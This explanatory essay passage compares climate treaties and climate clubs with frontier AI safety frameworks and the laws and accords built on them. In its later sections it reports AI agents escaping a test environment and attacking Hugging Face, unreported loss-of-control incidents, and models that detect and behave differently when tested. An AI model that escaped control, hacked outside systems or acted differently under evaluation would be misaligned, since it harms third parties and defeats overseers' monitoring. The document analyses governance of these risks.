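Barrett and Sunstein mostly explain different things. The balance of costs and benefits explains why the United States led the ozone talks, while the trade ban and the fund better explain why countries with less to gain, such as India, joined. Barrett accepts that the conditions for an ozone treaty were "unusually favourable". In the climate talks, no large emitter was eager to act alone, and countries faced no penalty for staying out.

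### Climate clubs

In 2015 Nordhaus proposed a way to create the missing penalty. Countries in his "climate club" would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He preferred this to a charge on each product's carbon content, which is harder to calculate and usually too small to make a country join. The EU's import charge is based on carbon content, so it creates only a partial club.

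Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 countries and regions, with carbon prices between $12.50 and $100 a tonne and tariffs between zero and 10%. Each region compared the cost of cutting its emissions with its share of the climate benefit and the tariffs it would avoid by joining. Without a tariff, no club was stable. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs, and at $100 a tonne even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. Clubs in the model therefore attracted members most easily at carbon prices well below the roughly €80 a tonne that companies pay in the EU.

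Nordhaus assumed that countries outside the club would not retaliate with tariffs. Barrett had warned in 2008 that blunt trade restrictions might start a trade war, especially if the targeted countries thought the underlying agreement was unfair. Later events support his warning. China held up Airbus orders when the EU tried to charge Chinese airlines, and the United States threatened sanctions over the shipping framework. A club without either country would face retaliation from a very large economy.

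Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) show in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that even without retaliation, tying trade to climate policy creates at best a coordination game. As in the ten-country example, the tariff works only if enough countries expect others to join.

Trade law is another obstacle. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised to treat one another's goods equally and to keep tariffs below agreed limits. They may make exceptions to protect the environment, but a tariff on every product from a country, clean or dirty, would be hard to justify on those grounds. Nordhaus accepted that governments would have to amend trade law. The Montreal ban was easier to defend because it applied only to the harmful chemicals and goods containing them.

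Barrett instead proposes narrower treaties for particular gases and industries, such as aluminium. In 2009 twelve countries made 82% of the world's supply, using two smelting technologies. A treaty could require the cleaner one everywhere, help poorer countries pay for it and ban imports from countries that refused. He and several co-authors were still calling for narrow, binding agreements in 2024, according to Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett*.

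The Kigali Amendment is good evidence for this approach, but in the shipping talks the United States and its allies prevented the adoption of rules, even though Barrett had named shipping as a suitable industry and port inspections would have made the rules enforceable. His approach also works best for goods that countries trade. A coal-fired power station that supplies local homes exports nothing, and Barrett concedes that trade restrictions could not enforce a standard for such plants.

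### A review of 224 evaluations

The ozone treaty is a single case, and it succeeded in unusually good conditions. To look for a general pattern, Steven Hoffman and colleagues collected 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022). The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance, according to Global Strategy Lab's *GSL publishes groundbreaking global legal epidemiological research*. Only those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects.

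Hoffman and colleagues also found that treaties with enforcement mechanisms tended to do better. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference, according to York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022). This is discouraging because the Paris Agreement relies on reporting and review.

Hoffman writes that ratification unexpectedly had much smaller effects than the earlier stages of a treaty's life, and that entry into force had none. He and his colleagues conclude that treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal, and less through legal force. The ozone treaty partly fits this, since many countries cut CFC use before they had to. The EU likewise built its carbon market before Kyoto took effect.

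Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, so the link between enforcement and success does not prove that enforcement would make a weak treaty work. Trade agreements are easier to enforce than climate agreements. A country that breaks WTO rules can lose its access to the injured country's market, but nobody can deny one country the benefits of a stable climate. An average over many environmental treaties can also hide a success like Montreal, whose effect is hard to measure statistically because almost every country joined, leaving few for comparison.

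Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work* nevertheless advises that, outside trade and finance, new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort. This advice goes further than the evidence, which needs to improve in quality and breadth, according to the same page. It also assumes that governments could have agreed on an enforceable treaty instead, but in the climate talks the largest emitters refused binding targets even when there were no serious penalties for missing them.

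## The comparison with risk thresholds that AI developers set themselves

The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made promises much like the pledges under the Paris Agreement. Each company decides how much risk from its own models it will accept and what it will do when a model reaches that limit. California, New York and the European Union have since made parts of these promises legally binding, but the companies still choose most of the limits. Some people want AI policy to copy the climate treaties, while others see those treaties as a warning. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because companies are easier to punish than countries and dangerous abilities are much harder to measure than carbon dioxide emissions.

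### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. "Frontier" models are the most capable of their time. They might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and developers might lose control of them.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the companies' central promise to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds.

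A typical framework works like this:

1. The developer describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a beginner to make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it.
2. It tests new models for that ability during development and before release.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as better protection against theft or filters that block dangerous answers.
4. If the safeguards are not good enough, the developer delays the release or stops work on the model.

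Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. As with climate policy, a few leaders wrote their own rules before there was a collective agreement that everyone should.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found 12 published frameworks in 2025, so eight of the 20 signatories still had none late that year. Only eight of the 12 frameworks set out conditions for halting development, although every signatory had promised to stop in the extreme case. Signatories faced no penalty for failing to publish a framework, just as countries faced none for submitting their 2035 climate pledges late. The number of published frameworks has probably risen since, because new laws require large developers to have one.

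### Three laws built on the frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53 was enacted on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, and took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, but it lets each developer decide which abilities would make a model that dangerous.

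According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to comply with its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation. A developer can change its framework if it publishes any material change and a short reason within 30 days.

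SB 53 therefore goes further than the Paris Agreement in one respect: a developer that breaks its own framework breaks California law, whereas a country that misses its Paris pledge does not break the treaty if it has made a proper effort. But the developer still decides what the framework contains. Suppose one company promises to test every model weekly but tests only monthly, while another promises to test once a year and does. The first can be fined, although it tests twelve times as often. This gives companies a reason to make weak or vague promises.

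New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes it as similar to SB 53. Under the RAISE Act, developers must describe in detail how they test for catastrophic risks and what safeguards they use, and must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has since passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

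The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to comply. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a developer that signs the code must define tiers of risk based on measurable abilities. At least one tier must lie beyond what current models can do, and the developer must estimate when its models will reach that tier. A company may refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must then show that it complies with the law by other means.

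| | Who chooses the threshold | What is punishable | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | Having no published framework, breaking it, or making false statements about risk | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The developer | Failing to report as required, or making false statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, but the European Commission can find its measures inadequate | Failing to assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

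The EU's penalty is the only one likely to worry a large developer. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, a thirty-thousandth of that sum. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market.

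### The first serious test in California

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to California's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

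*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack. One likely reason is that the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have judged whether a developer's own standard was good enough.

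In November 2026 California sued OpenAI anyway. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state wants $2,500 for each violation, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders to stop it. OpenAI has said it is isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely.

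Supporters of SB 53 never presented it as a complete answer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a bargain in which the companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. The resulting evidence is supposed to inform stricter laws later. The 1992 climate convention also began with reporting and left limits for later, and those limits were weak. But a state legislature can amend its law by majority vote, whereas the climate convention needed the consent of the countries it would bind.

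### The White House accord

The US government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start".

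The companies agreed on dates in December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards for the controls and, if possible, convene the board's independent committee |

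The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. It also has no common threshold for them to apply, so an auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as intended without assessing whether those controls are sufficient. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Seoul commitments but not the accord, which has six signatories, none of them Chinese.

### How closely this resembles Paris

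| | Paris Agreement | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Who pledges | Nearly every state | 20 companies under the Seoul commitments; large developers under the new laws |
| Who sets the content | Each country | Each company, although the EU can object |
| Shared goal | Warming well below 2°C | No agreed level of acceptable risk |
| Reporting | Every two years | A published framework, information about new models and, under the laws, incident reports |
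| Review | Outside experts check the reports but not whether the pledge is strong enough | Mostly voluntary; the EU can investigate |
| Tightening over time | Each pledge "will" go further than the last | No general rule; a company can loosen its framework |
| Exit | A year's notice, after three years | A company can drop a voluntary promise at any time, but escapes a law only by giving up the market |

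On paper, the voluntary part of the AI arrangement is weaker than the Paris Agreement on almost every point of comparison. The Paris Agreement has a temperature goal, so researchers can calculate how far the pledges fall short of it. Nobody can do the same for AI, because the companies have not agreed on how large a chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

A country that pledges to cut emissions has to start spending soon, but a developer that sets a risk threshold has to do little until one of its models gets close to it. That may take years, and by then the company may have a valuable product ready to sell. Developers can therefore promise thresholds easily and may be tempted to revise them when a model gets close. Canada did something similar under Kyoto when it accepted a target in 2002 and left the treaty just before it had to account for missing it.

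### One risk in three frameworks

The thresholds for cyberattacks show how hard the frameworks are to compare. Anterola and colleagues reproduce the wording three developers used in 2026.

| Developer | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model gives attackers enough extra help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, "High" level (April 2025) | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
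| Anthropic (February 2026) | None |

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the harm that would result, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Suppose a new model can break into well-defended company networks by itself, but the developer offers it only to a few security firms. The model would reach OpenAI's threshold but might not reach Google DeepMind's, because few attackers could use it and the extra harm might be small. OpenAI also has a higher "Critical" level, which has no equivalent at the other two companies.

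In its earlier framework, Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but said the right threshold was not yet clear. It dropped the category from the 2026 version without settling what the threshold should be, although it continued to test for the ability. A rule that each framework must be at least as strict as the last would probably have made the category harder to drop, but it might also have discouraged Anthropic from listing the risk in the first place.

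### A common measure

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that every developer would share, leaving each free to set a stricter one. For cyberattacks, they convert the different wordings into expected harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises attempts to 1,500 a year and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million a year.

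The method then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. If public access through the developer's own servers counts as 1 and adds $125 million, access for approved customers might count as 0.4 and add $50 million, and letting anyone download the model might count as 2 and add $250 million. If the common threshold were $100 million, the developer could offer the model to approved customers without extra safeguards, but not to the public.

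This would let an auditor compare companies, but the numbers are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative. They start from an estimate that cybercrime does $500 billion of damage worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The margin of error for the world's greenhouse gas emissions, by contrast, is only about a tenth of the total.

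For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they suggest watching whether progress speeds up beyond its past trend. They think this test already fits the wording of all three companies. Their work suggests that a shared threshold may be possible for some risks, but probably not yet for biological weapons, the risk that many people fear most.

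### Proposals that borrow from climate policy

So far, AI governance has borrowed most directly from climate governance in how it assesses the science. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI risks with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and makes no policy recommendations, which is roughly what the IPCC does for climate change. Proposals for rules are more contentious.

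**An AI Paris Agreement.** *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, proposes a broad treaty that governments could join quickly and add specific protocols to later, as they did after the 1992 climate convention. Advocates of an "AI Paris Agreement" would begin with pledges that governments write for themselves, as in the Paris Agreement. The main argument for this is that the two leading AI powers, China and the United States, might take part, since both joined Paris. Governments would at least learn from regular reports what the others were doing.

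But the Paris approach relies on countries strengthening weak pledges every five years, and AI abilities change much faster than that. Experiments on pledge and review also suggest that public scrutiny increases what participants promise more than it changes what they do.

Another proposal, **tradable compute permits**, would copy the EU's carbon market. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of calculations, known as compute, on specialised chips. A government, or a group of them, would cap the total compute used each year and issue permits that developers could buy and sell. The proposal is attractive because regulators can count and add up compute, as they do with tonnes of carbon dioxide.

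But compute is a poor measure of danger. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer would need only one permit to reach a level of performance that had required eight. The cap would have to fall by about 65% a year just to hold abilities steady.

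Trading permits could also make a cap on compute less effective. Carbon emissions do the same harm whichever factory buys the allowance, but a hundred small AI models are probably less dangerous than one model trained with a hundred times as much compute as each of them. The richest developer could buy most of the permits and build the most dangerous model while total compute stayed under the cap.

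**Internationally agreed red lines.** People who take the Paris Agreement as a warning want governments to set the limits themselves. They argue that a developer has a financial interest in setting its threshold too high, just as a government has an interest in pledging too little. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, with strong enforcement.

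A prohibition might be easier to agree on than an emission limit. Every economy used fossil fuels when the climate talks began, whereas no company earns money from a model that escapes human control. In that respect, a red line resembles a ban on a chemical that industry can do without. But developers do make money from the abilities that lead up to the line. A model that finds weaknesses in software, for example, helps defenders as well as attackers. Governments, including those of China and the United States, would still have to agree on a test for when a model had crossed the line.

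### Companies and states

The law can compel a company in ways that no treaty can compel a large country. A court can order OpenAI to change its practices, and the EU can fine it or remove its models from the European market. In this respect, a developer is more like a European glassworks under the carbon market than like Canada under Kyoto. A company's self-imposed threshold can become enforceable without a treaty as soon as one large jurisdiction passes a law.

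The free-rider problem then shifts from developers to governments. A country that restrains its own developers loses business and perhaps military advantage, while other countries share in the safety. American senators made the same complaint about Kyoto in 1997, and China would now be the obvious country to name in a similar resolution about AI.

According to Zhang and colleagues, China requires assessments before a public AI service opens, though these mainly address harmful content and security rather than catastrophes. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China make such frameworks compulsory. If it did, both countries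 would have similar procedures but might still set different limits.

### A few developers

Only a few companies can build the most capable models, whereas nearly 200 countries take part in the climate talks. Small groups find it easier to agree and to notice when somebody cheats.

But AI safety may need every one of those developers. If nine of the ten countries in the earlier example each cut a tonne, the world gets nine tenths of the benefit, whereas a terrorist who wants help making a biological weapon can get it from one developer even if the other nine refuse. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. It applies mainly to misuse, because a developer that prevents an accident in its own laboratory makes the world safer whatever its competitors do.

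Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", according to Anterola and colleagues, and Google DeepMind says its framework will protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Unlike the EU's conditional Copenhagen pledge, which offered a deeper emissions cut if others did more, this condition allows weaker safeguards if others do less. One careless competitor could therefore lower the standard for several companies.

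The group may also grow. As training becomes more efficient, more companies can match what only the leaders could do a year or two earlier. And once a developer lets people download a model, anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards.

### Measuring an ability

Researchers can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, even if its government doesn't cooperate. They have no similar way to calculate what an AI model can do. Testers may fail to find an ability that a skilled user later discovers.

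Small improvements can also have large effects. Anterola and colleagues point to a test in which a model must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. A model with a 95% chance of completing each step would finish the attack about 19% of the time, while one with a 98% chance would finish it about 52% of the time. One of a developer's models could therefore be safely below a threshold and the next far above it.

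Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Carmakers have deliberately programmed engines to run more cleanly during emissions tests, but a model may behave differently in a test without its developer intending or knowing it.

Outsiders also depend on the developer for much of their information. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An outside auditor with access to a company's internal records could narrow that gap. Regular audits may therefore be more valuable for AI than for emissions, which outsiders can partly check themselves.

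### The developer's own stake in safety

An AI developer whose model causes an accident can lose customers and investors, and can be successfully sued. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling its shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company's home state sued it in November. Developers therefore have a stronger selfish reason to be careful than most governments have to cut emissions. The United States had a similar selfish reason to protect the ozone layer.

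That incentive weakens as the possible accident gets larger, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, its developer would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, and a safeguard that removes the risk costs $300 million. The safeguard would prevent an expected $1 billion of damage but save the company only $100 million on average, so a company that looked only at its own finances would not buy it.

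Competition can weaken the incentive further, because a delay sets a developer back immediately, while an accident may never happen. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.
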